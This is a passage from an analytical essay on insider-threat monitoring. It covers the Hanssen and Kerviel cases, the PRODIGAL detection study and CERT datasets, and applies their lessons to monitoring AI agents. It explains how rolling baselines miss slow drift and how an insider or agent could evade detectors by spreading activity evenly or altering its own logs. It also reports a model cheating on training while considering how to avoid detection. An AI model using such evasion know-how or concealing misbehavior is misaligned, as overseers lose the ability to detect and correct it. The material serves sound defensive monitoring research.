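Monitoring can fail because a spy's records look like everyone else's, or because they look different and nobody reads them. Montes is mainly an example of the first failure, and Hanssen's searches from 1997 to 2001 are an example of the second. A more sensitive detector would not have caught him unless somebody acted on its results. In his earlier years, the records were often missing. When the FBI learned in 1986 that the Soviets had arrested two of its most valuable KGB sources, its document controls were so poor that a task force could not determine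 which employees had had access to their cases.

A rough calculation shows how much reading the logs matters. Suppose the FBI had reviewed the searches of a random 1% of its employees each year, and any reviewer who saw Hanssen's would have recognized the problem. Over three and a half years, the chance of reaching him would have been

1 − 0.99^3.5 ≈ 3.5%.

Reviewing 20% of employees a year would have raised it to about 54%. Software that applied the rule about names to every search would have found him at once, as long as someone followed up on the alert.

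The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) describes the case of Leandro Aragoncillo, an FBI analyst in New Jersey who passed documents to current and former Philippine officials. In November 2004, a coworker saw the search terms "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted on his screen. She knew his group worked on terrorism, and she told the security officer the same day. The officer doubted anything was wrong, because the screen faced the room and anyone walking past could see it. He never considered auditing Aragoncillo's searches. The FBI ran an audit in July 2005, and its espionage investigators took up the case on the day they learned the results.

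By then, the FBI had told agents on its most sensitive cases to check every 90 days who had opened their files, a change it made after Hanssen's arrest. These checks could reveal an intruder in one case, but if someone browsed hundreds of cases, each reviewer would see only part of the activity. With AI agents, software can read every line of every log, so fewer warning signs should go unread. A person may still have to decide what an alert means, as the security officer did with Aragoncillo.

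### Graves's case for AI counterintelligence

In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (2026), an article for the national security publication Lawfare, Melissa Graves uses Hanssen as one of her main examples. Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college, concludes from his case and that of CIA spy Aldrich Ames that trusted insiders who understand how an institution checks them can shape what it sees. She thinks AI systems with sensitive access pose a similar problem.

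Hanssen's case supports this only in part. He shaped what people believed with his story about the printer and his report of his own break-in. He also hid his name from his Russian handlers, which made it harder for anyone in Moscow to betray him. But he did not disguise his searches, and he understood mostly that nobody was looking. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concludes that he was not a master spy, and points out that he deposited KGB cash in his own name at a bank one block from FBI headquarters.

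Hanssen told the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs that if the FBI had monitored computer use, he "probably wouldn't have been making the kind of queries" he made. His claim is plausible, although it was easy to make after his arrest and put some of the blame on the FBI. If it is true, monitoring he knew about might have ended the searches without ending the spying. Something similar happened in a 2026 training run at Google, where a warning sign faded while the behavior continued.

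However, Hanssen took most of what he gave the Russians after 1999 from the case system, so avoiding it would have left him with less to give them. He conceded that monitoring might have prevented some disclosures. Monitoring can therefore reduce the harm an insider does even if it never identifies the insider.

Graves wants intelligence agencies to appoint AI counterintelligence officers. These officers would review which data each AI agent had used and which reports it had influenced, check whether it behaved differently in high-stakes work than in routine work, and keep retesting models after deployment. Comparing high-stakes with routine work would miss an agent that misbehaves equally in both.

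Graves's other suggestions rely on the fact that developers can, to a limited extent, inspect a model's internal activity, whereas the FBI could not inspect Hanssen's thoughts. She cites a tool from the AI company Anthropic that translates this activity into text. When the company's model Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the tool indicated that the model was considering how to avoid detection. Such evidence does not depend on a change in the model's behavior, so it could in principle expose a model that was misaligned from the start. Graves does not estimate how often it would.

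## Jérôme Kerviel: unauthorized trading that grew step by step

Nobody read the log of Hanssen's searches, but staff at the French bank Société Générale read the alerts that the trader Jérôme Kerviel set off, and closed dozens of them before one exposed him. Kerviel joined the bank in August 2000, in a department that processes and checks traders' deals, and later became a junior trader. His unauthorized positions started small in 2005 and had reached €49 billion when the bank found them in January 2008. They cost the bank €4.9 billion.

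As far as anyone knows, Kerviel did not join the bank intending to trade without authorization, so his case mainly tests whether monitoring can catch gradual change. The most detailed account is *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of Société Générale's internal inspectors. The bank had an interest in where the inspectors put the blame. They also could not question Kerviel's former manager, who had left, or put their suspicions to Kerviel's assistant, because of the criminal investigation.

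### From €10 million to €49 billion

Kerviel's job was to sell a type of leveraged investment to clients and offset the bank's risk. From July 2007 he also traded on small price differences in competitors' products. Neither activity should have left the bank with a large bet on whether the market would rise or fall. Kerviel made such bets anyway, first on individual shares and then on stock indexes, and held them for days or months.

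Kerviel hid his unauthorized trades by entering fictitious ones that seemed to cancel them out, then deleting the fictitious trades before other departments were due to check them. The inspectors found more than a thousand of these fictitious trades. When people asked questions, he gave false explanations, and seven times he backed them up with forged emails.

| Date | Approximate size of the hidden position |
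|---|---|
| July 2005 | €10 million in Allianz shares |
| August 2006 | €140 million in shares |
| January 24, 2007 | €850 million in index futures |
| End of February 2007 | €2.6 billion |
| End of March 2007 | €5.6 billion |
| July 19, 2007 | More than €30 billion |
| End of August 2007 | Close to zero |
| October 31, 2007 | €30 billion |
| December 31, 2007 | Zero in index futures |
| January 18, 2008 | €49 billion |

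The growth was uneven, since Kerviel built up and closed two huge positions in 2007 before starting a third. The fastest growth in early 2007 coincided with a gap in supervision. His manager resigned in January, and the bank did not fill the post until April. In the meantime, nobody on the desk used the position-monitoring software, and in March Kerviel approved the earnings figures for his own main account.

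By the end of 2007 he had made a secret profit of about €1.5 billion. The position he built in January 2008 was larger than the bank's equity of €31.3 billion, and the bank lost €6.4 billion closing it. The inspectors found no sign that he had taken money for himself. But some of the hidden profit went into his declared results, which affected his bonus. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) records that he received a bonus of €60,000 for 2006, and that he asked for €600,000 for 2007 and got €300,000.

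### Seventy-four alerts

The inspectors defined an alert as any email exchange in which control staff raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They found 74 between June 2006 and January 2008, most of them in 2007. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and could not link the other 10. They made these judgments in hindsight, and the interim list three months earlier had 75 entries.

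| Type of check | Alerts | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Market risk | 25 | Blamed recurring data entry problems, told Kerviel and his managers, and checked that the figures returned to normal |
| Monthly comparison of trading and accounting figures | 13 | Accepted his explanations and corrections, even improbable ones |
| Trades with a missing broker or counterparty | 10 | Accepted his answers without checking them |
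| Accounting review | 7 | Confirmed that the balances matched internal management data |
| Entry of trades | 6 | Accepted his answers without checking them |
| Comparison with a subsidiary's accounts | 5 | Accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Settlement and reconciliation of trades | 4 | Accepted a correction or a promise to cancel |
| Risk that a counterparty fails to pay | 2 | Did not try to understand his explanation |
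| Brokerage fees | 1 | Confirmed that the fees matched the invoices |
| Regulatory capital | 1 | Kept asking, which exposed the fraud |

Société Générale concluded that staff had mostly followed their procedures, which told them to resolve discrepancies. Kerviel always offered a quick way to do so. Once he cancelled or changed a suspicious trade, the discrepancy disappeared and the employee could close the alert without checking whether his explanation was true. In one case the question went to his assistant, who belonged to a separate department and passed on Kerviel's explanation unchanged.

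Kerviel also varied his methods, so he dealt with different people and each department saw only a few of the alerts. Some amounts were very large, including a €1.1 billion discrepancy with a subsidiary in June 2007, but staff did not report even these to their superiors unless a procedure required it. Accounting anomalies did reach two of his managers that spring, but neither reacted.

The bank also received an outside warning in November 2007, when the German derivatives exchange Eurex asked about Kerviel's trading and mentioned that he had bought 6,000 futures contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. The bank's compliance staff replied with Kerviel's own explanations.

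After the fraud, the inspectors searched the bank's trading businesses for people who had used similar techniques or had similar warning signs, such as taking little vacation or earning fast-growing profits. They identified 315 people whose profiles needed examination. They interviewed these people and their managers, checked their trades and found no other fraud of this kind. Even a search based on a known case flagged hundreds of people who had not done what Kerviel did.

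### The check that exposed him

The alert that led to Kerviel's discovery came from eight fictitious trades he had entered to hide his 2007 profit. In early January 2008 he changed their counterparty from a subsidiary of the bank to an outside broker. On January 7 the daily risk report showed a very large exposure to this broker, and staff suspected an error. An employee asked Kerviel about it the next day, but she later admitted she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the trades on January 9. The exposure disappeared from the daily report, and the risk department considered the problem solved.

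But on January 8, the day before Kerviel cancelled the eight trades, the bank had copied its trading data for a separate calculation of how much capital regulators required it to hold. That calculation still included the trades. On January 15 it produced a far higher figure than the accounting staff expected, because the trades had added about €3 billion to the bank's risk-weighted assets. The capital requirement is a small percentage of those assets. The staff asked Kerviel to explain, could not follow his answers, and brought in their managers.

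Over the next three days he named a different counterparty and sent two more forged emails. On Friday, January 18, managers decided to call the bank he had named. The call, planned for Saturday, revealed that the trades did not exist.

Kerviel could edit the records behind the daily report, but not the copy. The call let the bank check against the other bank's records, which did not depend on anything he had entered. AI agents that can alter their own logs create a similar problem, which a company can reduce by storing copies where the agents have no access.

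### What the courts made of his defense

Kerviel admitted taking the positions and entering fictitious trades, but insisted that his superiors knew and let him continue because he was making money. His lawyers argued that anyone could have found his positions in the trading database "in three clicks," and that the effects on the bank's cash were obvious.

The Paris criminal court convicted Kerviel in October 2010 of breach of trust, forgery and fraudulently entering data. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt de la Cour d'Appel* (2012) upheld the convictions. The appeal judges accepted that his managers tolerated some unauthorized bets, but only modest ones of 300 to 500 futures contracts that he closed the same day. His whole desk had a limit of €125 million for positions held overnight.

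The judges also doubted the "three clicks" claim. Managers supervised traders through automatic summaries of risk and profit, and Kerviel's fictitious trades had falsified both. He made about 800 futures trades a day in 2007, and a bank official testified that a database search could find anything if the person searching knew what to look for. His new manager had received two hours of training on the database and did not use it. The claim that everyone knew is also hard to reconcile with Kerviel's own statement to investigators that the bank would probably have made him close his positions if he had not hidden them.

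The French news site Mediapart describes a report on the case whose writer found it "barely plausible" that Kerviel's direct superior had missed the alerts, given how many there were in 2007.

France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Cour de cassation (2014), upheld the convictions but annulled the damages ruling and sent that issue to another court. In 2016 the appeal court in Versailles found Kerviel only "partially responsible" for the loss and cut the damages to €1 million, as Euronews (2016) reported. The court found that the bank's faults had played a major and decisive role. When Kerviel challenged his dismissal, the Cour de cassation (2021) ruled against him and held that serious failures in the bank's controls did not make his misconduct less serious.

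So the courts found both that Kerviel had deceived the bank and that its weak controls had allowed the deception to grow. The positions his managers knowingly tolerated were much smaller than the ones he hid, but they grew too, as each new level became normal and people judged the next one against it. Kerviel's 2005 manager testified that Kerviel could at first take same-day positions of up to €1 million. That year the manager discovered the Allianz position, which Kerviel had held overnight. Kerviel received an oral warning, and a month later his limit went up to €5 million. By 2007, according to a colleague, management knew of same-day bets of €30 million to €50 million.

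### How a rolling baseline loses track of growth

Software with a rolling baseline can make the same mistake. Take a daily measure of an agent's behavior, such as the number of files it opens, and scale it so that its normal standard deviation is 1. Let it drift upward by 0.01 a day. A 30-day rolling baseline averages the previous 30 days, which are 15.5 days old on average. Its mean therefore lags behind the current level by

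15.5 × 0.01 = 0.155.

The expected gap stays at 0.155 after a month, a year or ten years, so it never gets near an alert threshold of 3. Daily noise still causes an alert about once every 390 days, compared with once every 630 for an agent that isn't drifting, but no analyst could tell the two agents apart from that difference.

With a frozen baseline, the gap keeps growing and reaches 3 on day 300. Noise will push some days over the threshold earlier, with an even chance of at least one alert by about day 94. But an analyst who sees a single alert in three months may well dismiss it as chance.

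Kerviel's positions show the same contrast between rolling and frozen baselines on a larger scale. Between January 24 and July 19, 2007, his index position grew about 35-fold. If it had grown at a constant rate, roughly 2% a day, each day's position would have been only about 35% above the average of the previous 30 days. Whether that would trigger an alert depends on how much a trader's positions normally vary. With a baseline frozen in January 2007, the July position would have been 35 times the baseline. In January 2008, either kind of baseline should have flagged his trading, because his position went from zero to €49 billion in less than three weeks.

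All of this assumes that the software had access to the true positions. The bank's risk reports showed his net position after the fictitious trades, which stayed small, so no baseline would have revealed growth in it. But his declared earnings rose from €7 million in 2006 to €43 million in 2007, and by early November his main account was responsible for up to 60% of the deposits that his division had to post with its clearing broker in Frankfurt. The department that received the daily deposit figures never analyzed them by account.

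Comparing Kerviel with his peers gave mixed results. His declared profit from trading on the bank's own account ranked 15th among 143 traders, which is good but not suspicious. The cash balance of his main account reached €1.3 billion at the end of 2007, but other accounts on his desk had also passed that level. The balance looked odd only next to that of an account that did nearly the same work, which averaged minus €110 million. A peer baseline built from the whole desk would not have flagged it.

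### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, is designed for changes too small to stand out on any one day. The British statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for quality control in factories. It keeps a running total of how far each day exceeds a fixed baseline, after subtracting a small allowance for ordinary variation:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + today's deviation − allowance).

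The test signals when the total passes a limit. Common settings are an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, both in standard deviations. The total can never fall below zero, so an agent cannot use a long quiet period to offset later deviations.

In the drift example, ignoring noise, nothing accumulates for the first 50 days because the deviation is no larger than the allowance. Day 51 then adds 0.01, day 52 adds 0.02, and so on. After n such days the total is

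0.01 × n(n + 1) / 2,

which comes to 4.96 for n = 31 and 5.28 for n = 32. The test therefore signals on day 82, when the measure is only 0.82 above its starting point. Noise usually brings the signal forward, since random high days add to the total.

The drawback is false alarms. A run of high days can push the total past 5 even when nothing has changed. Douglas Montgomery's textbook *Introduction to Statistical Quality Control* gives an average of 465 days between false alarms for a version that watches for both increases and decreases. A one-sided test, which watches only for increases, has half as many, or about one every 930 days. At that rate, a company with 1,000 agents would have to investigate about one false alarm a day, or more than twenty if it tracked twenty unrelated measures for each agent.

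Raising the limit from 5 to 8 delays the signal in the example by only eight days, to day 90. By a standard approximation, it also reduces false alarms to about one every 19,000 days per agent, or one every 19 days across the 1,000 agents. These figures assume that daily values are independent and follow a bell curve. Real agent records often have busy weeks and occasional extreme days, so false alarms would probably be more frequent.

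CUSUM also needs a fixed baseline. If engineers use deviations from a 30-day rolling mean instead, the drifting agent exceeds the baseline by 0.155 on average. That is less than the allowance, so the running total keeps falling back to zero. The test also doesn't help with an agent that was misaligned from the start and behaves consistently, because its deviations average zero.

The bank could have done something similar with its alerts, but nobody kept a running total of the anomalies that different departments had found in Kerviel's trades. The total would have reached dozens in 2007. A busy but honest trader might also have produced a long list, however, and the bank did not publish comparable figures for other traders.

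### Honest change and drift in AI agents

Because CUSUM needs a frozen baseline, it also raises alerts about legitimate change. If a company gives an agent a new task that raises a measure by two standard deviations, CUSUM adds about 1.5 a day to its running total, signals on the fourth day, and keeps signaling until somebody resets the baseline. At Société Générale, the average transaction volume on Kerviel's part of the trading floor doubled in 2007, so CUSUM with a baseline frozen in 2006 would probably have raised alerts about many of his colleagues as well.

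New model versions can have the same effect. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions. The model's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. A company using the model would have seen a sudden change that it had not caused and could not easily explain.

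Resetting the baseline after each update stops these alerts, but it also hides any drift that has already built up. If an agent has moved 0.8 standard deviations by the time of the update, the new baseline will include that shift as normal behavior. A company could limit this by giving the old and new versions the same fixed tasks before the reset, to measure how much of the change came from the update. But an agent that recognized the tasks as a test might behave differently on them.

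Direct evidence on drift in AI agents comes mostly from simulations. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents an explicit goal and then exposed them to pressure toward competing goals. Every model they tested drifted to some degree. The best, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional software around it, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (units of text, usually a word or part of one) in the hardest setting. Drift was associated with a growing tendency to repeat earlier patterns as the agent's record got longer.

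*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated stock-trading environment from the earlier study. Most resisted the pressure, but many drifted when they had to continue from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted.

These experiments measured drift within a single long run, whereas the CUSUM example concerns drift over months. If each run starts afresh, so does the drift, and a baseline of daily totals may stay flat even though the end of every long run goes wrong. Comparing the end of a run with its beginning can also mislead, because a coding agent naturally reads more at first and edits more later. Engineers would do better to compare the late stages of different runs, preferably by different models, since copies of the same model may drift in the same way.

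## PRODIGAL: insider detection tested on a real company's records

Three cases, those of Montes, Hanssen and Kerviel, are too few to show how often monitoring catches an insider. The best measurements on real employees come from PRODIGAL, an experimental detection system that researchers tested on the computer records of about 5,500 people at an unnamed company. It detected many of the simulated insiders. But each of them was a presumably honest employee whose records the testers had altered for a month or less, so the tests never included someone who was disloyal from the first day.

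PRODIGAL was part of Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The defense contractor SAIC, later renamed Leidos, developed PRODIGAL with four universities. Dark Reading's *DARPA Developing Tech To Stop Insider Threats* (2010) quotes DARPA's call for ideas, which gave "an innocent insider becoming malicious" as an example of what it wanted to catch early, so the program was looking for change from the beginning. According to Defense One's *DARPA program seeks early detection of insider threats* (2011), ADAMS started in the summer of 2011, and by October an early prototype could detect some types of threat.

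### Simulated insiders in real records

A commercial program called SureView ran on the employees' computers and recorded their logins, emails, instant messages, file operations, printing and web visits. Each employee generated about 1,000 records a day, and the whole company generated about 5.5 million. The researchers saw codes instead of names.

PRODIGAL's developers had no confirmed insiders to look for, so an independent red team led by CERT, a cybersecurity division at Carnegie Mellon University, created some. A red team plays the attacker in a test. *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data* (Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team wrote scenarios based on documented cases, picked real employees whose work suited the roles, and added malicious actions to their genuine records. The developers learned what had been added only after they had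 produced their results.

The first full results, covering September and October 2012, are in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013). The red team altered the records of 13 employees on 98 user-days (a user-day is everything one person did on one day) in September, and 6 employees on 44 user-days in October. Senator and colleagues report that the alterations affected about 0.2% of users and 0.08% of user-days overall.

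In the main scenario, three employees conspire over email and instant messages to steal intellectual property and start their own company. The red team ran it six times in the two months. In October, the activity it added made up only about half a percent of each conspirator's total.

### Features and baselines

A retired US intelligence officer helped the developers work out what insiders do at each stage, from exploring a system to covering their tracks. From this they defined more than 100 features, including the number of attachments an employee sent, the number of computers they logged into, and the share of their file operations that involved removable drives.

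Many of these features were weak on their own but useful in combination. When the developers removed the 29 features that varied least, one detector's AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.793. They concluded that analysts who watched only a few obvious measures would probably miss the important combinations.

The developers also tried several ways of measuring each user-day. They used raw counts, and they compared the day with the same employee's other days, with all employees on the same day, and with the employee's work group. In the 2013 study, ranking each day among the same employee's days gave the best results.

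Suppose an employee works 20 days in a month and copies a different number of files each day. The software gives the busiest day a score of 100, the next 95, and so on down to 5. If the red team adds large thefts on seven days, those days will score from 70 to 100. Everyone has a busiest day, so a score of 100 for copying is not suspicious in itself, but it is much rarer for copying, use of removable drives and messaging to peak on the same day.

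### How two of the detectors worked

Relational pseudo-anomaly detection (RPAD) looks for unusual combinations like this. It takes a sample of real user-days, treats them as normal, and generates an equal number of artificial ones. For each artificial day, it draws the value of each feature separately and at random from the real data, so each value is realistic but the usual relationships between features are lost. An artificial day might combine 50 sent emails with almost no time at the computer. RPAD then trains a classifier to separate real days from artificial ones. A real day gets a high anomaly score if its combination of values is more typical of the artificial days.

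The repeated impossible discrimination ensemble, or RIDE, splits the records at random into two halves and trains a flexible learning algorithm to work out which half each record came from. Because the split is random, the algorithm can succeed only by memorizing individual records, which is easiest for records that resemble no others. RIDE repeats this 100 times and gives the highest scores to the records the algorithm memorizes most consistently. In its most successful version, each record contained one employee's totals for a month, measured against the rest of the company. This was a peer baseline, whereas the best version of RPAD compared employees with themselves.

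RPAD and RIDE both did well in October. RPAD reached an AUC of 0.979 on user-days, and RIDE reached 0.981 on monthly totals. RIDE ranked all six employees with altered records in its top 228 of about 5,500 people.

### What a lift of 65 means

Even an AUC of 0.979 means that, on average, 2.1% of harmless user-days rank above a bad one. In a month with about 150,000 user-days, that is more than 3,000. David Bader of Georgia Tech, one of the project's leaders, said analysts might have time to investigate five anomalies a day. A detector's usefulness to them therefore depends on how many real cases appear near the top of the list.

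Lift measures this. Young, Goldberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Domain Knowledge to Detect Insider Threats in Computer Activities*, define it for the top k cases as

lift = (share of bad cases in the top k) / (share of bad cases among all cases scored).

A lift of 1 is no better than picking cases at random. Senator and colleagues report a lift of 65 for the top 50 user-days. At a base rate of 0.08%, the share of bad cases in the top 50 would be

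65 × 0.08% = 5.2%,

which is 2.6 user-days out of 50. An analyst who read all 50 would find two or three real cases and 47 or 48 false alarms.

The published hit counts are consistent with this:

| Detector | Month | AUC | Hits in top 50 | Hits in top 500 | Hits in top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPAD, compared with own days | September (98 bad user-days) | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| RPAD, compared with all users that day | September | 0.863 | 2 | 20 | 57 |
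| Ambitious Leader | September | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |
| RPAD, compared with own days | October (44 bad user-days) | 0.979 | 2 | 5 | 37 |
| Ambitious Leader | October | 0.789 | 6 | 12 | 15 |

If September also had about 150,000 user-days, two hits in the top 50 give a lift of about 61, close to the reported 65. In October, two hits in the top 50 would give a lift of about 136, because there were fewer bad user-days to find. The analyst would have to read 48 false alarms in either month, so a lift figure is hard to interpret without the base rate.

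Two hits can still be very useful. In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues (2014) report that the best detector ranked the top user-days for October's two groups of conspirators 13th and 17th. An analyst checking five user-days a day would have reached both within four working days and could then have investigated the employees' contacts. Finding most of the 44 bad user-days would have taken far longer. RPAD's top 5,000 included 37 of them, and checking all 5,000 at the same pace would have taken 1,000 working days.

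The table also shows that a higher AUC doesn't always mean a more useful list. Ambitious Leader had a lower AUC than RPAD but many more hits near the top. Its developers designed it for one kind of plot, in which someone recruits coworkers to help steal intellectual property. They did not know the red team's plans, but the main plot turned out to be similar. The detector adds each employee's file activity to that of the people they exchange messages with, so several small thefts count together. In September it left out 33 of the 98 bad user-days because they did not fit its assumptions, which lowered its AUC.

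A detector for unusual web activity, by contrast, performed about as well as chance, with an AUC of 0.477 in September and 0.507 in October, because the simulated insiders made little use of the web. Senator and colleagues conclude that such tests need to be repeated with different kinds of insiders.

### Eight months, then sixteen

Young and colleagues used eight months of data, from September 2012 to April 2013. The red team ran 13 scenarios, with variations, 27 times in all. No detector was best throughout, and in practice nobody would know in advance which one to trust, so the researchers combined the detectors' scores into an ensemble.

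The ensemble software first collects the top 1% of user-days from every detector into a provisional list of suspects. It begins with the detector whose scores best match this list. Then it tries adding the others, starting with those whose scores agree least with the current ensemble's, and keeps each one only if the combined scores match the list at least as well as before. The final score is the average across the detectors in the ensemble. None of these steps uses the red team's answers.

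The ensemble's monthly AUC ranged from 0.72 in November to 0.90 in January, and was always at least 90% of the best individual detector's. Even in January, on average about 10% of harmless user-days ranked above a bad one, or some 15,000 in a month of 150,000 user-days. But some bad user-days ranked much higher. In April, the best detector's top-ranked user-day belonged to one of two conspirators whose simulated activity made up less than 0.5% of what they did that month.

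Comparing each employee's activity across days was less dependable than the first study suggested. It produced the best detector only in September and October, when the red team mostly used the startup plot. Young and colleagues explain that a surge in file activity over five consecutive days exposed the conspirators in October, and this comparison should pick up that kind of change. In the other six months, the best detectors used raw counts or compared employees with the rest of the company.

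The final report, *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* by Goldberg, Young and colleagues (2017), covers 16 months, 28 scenarios and 54 simulated cases. The ensemble's average AUC was 0.85, the same in the new months as in the old ones. Detectors that compared an employee's day with that employee's other days were best in only three of the 16 months. This is encouraging for catching insiders with no honest past, since the other detectors did not depend on an honest past, but the researchers never tested them on such a person.

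### No insider was bad from the start

The red team limited each simulated case to one month, and Young and colleagues support this choice with CERT's finding that two-thirds of known insider scenarios take less than a month. The limit kept the monthly experiments separate and comparable, but it excluded the remaining third of scenarios, including any career as long as Montes's. It also meant that each insider's malicious activity was added to the genuine records of someone the researchers presumed honest.

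The effect on the results depends on the baseline. Suppose the employee with 20 working days has stolen 40 files every day since he was hired. Adding 40 to every day's count doesn't change the order of the days, so they still score from 5 to 100, exactly as they would if he stole nothing.

If a detector used only scores like these, and the thefts left no other trace, his days would be scattered through the ranking at random. The lift would be 1. With 0.08% of user-days bad, the expected number of hits in the top 50 would be

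50 × 0.0008 = 0.04,

or about one hit every 25 months, compared with two or three a month at a lift of 65.

An insider who steals in bursts is easier to catch, even if the bursts began on his first day at work. If he copies hundreds of files on two days a month, those days will stand out from the other 18 working days. His records for any one month could look much like the records the red team made by altering an honest employee's, so PRODIGAL might well flag him. To avoid standing out, he has to spread his thefts evenly or steal so often that the thefts look normal. A long history of bursts could still help him, because an analyst who finds similar days in earlier months may decide that they are part of his job.

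Comparing an employee with others does not depend on when the thefts began. The results for detectors that used raw counts or company-wide comparisons should therefore apply, at least in part, to an insider who was disloyal from the start. But a patient insider might take less each day than the red team's characters did, or find a job like Montes's, where reading the secrets is part of the work.

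Young and colleagues recognized part of the problem, warning that insiders who turn malicious gradually "can create baselines of apparently normal activity," which makes them harder to detect. The red team's one-month limit left little room to test such gradual change.

In scoring the system, Senator and colleagues also assumed that everything the real employees did was legitimate, which was reasonable because malicious insiders are rare. But if one of the 5,500 had been a spy since joining, the researchers would have counted every alert about that person as a false alarm. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that without knowing whether any real employees were malicious, they could measure only how well the system found the red team's additions, not its true precision or false alarm rate.

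The paper also describes a version for everyday use, which rescored employees every week against a rolling four-week baseline, so it could miss slow changes in behavior. This version ran without simulated insiders, so its detection rate wasn't measured.

### The synthetic datasets behind most later studies

Few researchers can get a real company's records, so most later work on insider detection has relied on artificial ones. The standard source is a series of datasets that the software company ExactData and CERT's parent institute made for ADAMS. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer (2013) explain how they simulated 500 days of computer use at a large organization, including the employees' friendships, interests and job satisfaction, and added a few insiders.

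Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, reviewed 131 studies that used these datasets between 2013 and September 2025. Nearly half used version 4.2, in which 70 of 1,000 users (7%) are insiders. Fewer than a quarter used the more realistic version 6.2, in which 5 of 4,000 users (about 0.1%) are insiders. Jurišić and Tomičić argue that the high base rate in version 4.2 inflates the published results, and add that researchers rarely report how many alerts an analyst would have to read to find an insider.

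The CERT datasets share PRODIGAL's limitation. Version 6.2 has five scenarios, and none describes an employee who is already an insider on the first day of the data. In one, an employee works after hours, uploads data to WikiLeaks and leaves. In another, a system administrator steals a supervisor's password and sends an alarming mass email. In the longest, a user searches a colleague's computer and emails files home over three months. Glasser and Lindauer describe a scenario in which an employee becomes angry about layoffs, grows less punctual, and then uploads company documents to Dropbox.

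The documentation for version 4.2, *Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes*, lists "radical changes in behavior" among the signals that detectors may use. It also mentions logins at times unusual for that user, and the use of removable drives by people who don't normally use them. Any study based on these datasets has the same gap, even a 2025 or 2026 study with a new algorithm.

Glasser and Lindauer acknowledge that they chose many of the settings ad hoc because they had no comparable real records. They say their data can confirm that a detector finds a specified kind of anomaly, but not that people who show this anomaly are more likely to be malicious. A high score on the CERT data therefore partly measures how well a detector fits its creators' assumptions about insiders, including the assumption that an insider's behavior changes.

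Older datasets contain an even sharper change in behavior. Glasser and Lindauer mention two, one with the typed commands of 50 users and another with the computer activity of 18. Researchers used them to study masqueraders, people who take over someone else's account, so the behavior changes because a different person is using the account.

A newer simulator called Chimera uses AI agents to play both ordinary employees and insiders. According to *Dataset and Source Code*, the project's web page, existing detectors average an F1 score of 0.99 on CERT's data but only 0.83 on Chimera's. F1 combines precision and detection rate, and a perfect detector scores 1. Researchers could use a simulator like this to make one employee hostile from the first day and another hostile later, then compare how often a detector catches each.

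Such an experiment is much harder with real people, because a red team would have to rewrite years of someone's records convincingly. With AI agents, researchers can train a model to pursue a hidden goal before they record any of its work.

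## Anomaly detectors tested on the records of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test anomaly detectors on the records of AI agents, and some of the scores are comparable to PRODIGAL's. But the bad runs in these tests come from agents that received a harmful request, read instructions planted by an attacker, or failed at a legitimate task. None of the tests includes an agent that was already pursuing the wrong goal when researchers recorded the baseline.

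### Training on employees and testing on agents

Bipin Rimal (2026) tested whether detectors for human insiders also work on AI agents. Employee logs and agent traces contain different kinds of events, so Rimal converted both into a shared set of features and ran three detectors on data from five domains.

The first detector, an isolation forest, measures how easily random cuts separate a record from the rest. Suppose 99 agent runs make between 5 and 40 tool calls each, and one run makes 400. A cut at a random point between 5 and 400 has a 91% chance of separating the unusual run from all the others. An ordinary run takes many more cuts to separate. The software repeats this with many features and gives the highest anomaly scores to the records that need the fewest cuts. The second, an LSTM autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses a sequence and tries to rebuild it. It does this poorly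 when the sequence is unlike those it trained on. The third, deep clustering, sorts records into groups and looks for records that fit none of them.

An isolation forest trained on 329,000 employee user-days retained 97% of its detection power on agent traces. Retention compares the transferred detector with one trained on agent traces, so 97% is not the share of bad runs it caught. If the measure is AUC, 97% retention means an AUC of about 0.78 when the agent-trained detector reaches 0.80, but only about 0.58 when it reaches 0.60. Even random guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, would have 62.5% retention relative to a detector that reaches 0.80.

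On one set of benchmarks, in which agents call tools through a standard interface, the detector trained on employees did slightly better than one trained on the benchmarks' own records (104.8% retention), possibly because the benchmarks offered too little training data. The result also suggests that the detector responds to general signs of oddness, since a baseline made from employees contains nothing about what is normal for a particular agent.

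That could be useful against an agent misaligned from the start, because its misbehavior cannot have entered a baseline made from people. But the detector would flag the agent only if the misbehavior looked odd by these general measures, and harmless agents may look odd next to people too. (The number of user-days suggests that they came from the synthetic CERT datasets, where insiders turn bad partway through.)

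*Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports a less favorable result for isolation forests, which miss differences in meaning between agent runs. Its own detector, a small neural network that reads the steps in order, reached F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on synthetic benchmarks. The two findings on isolation forests are compatible, because an isolation forest can catch a run with far too many tool calls and still miss one with a normal number of calls and a harmful plan.

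### A blind spot that came from the test data

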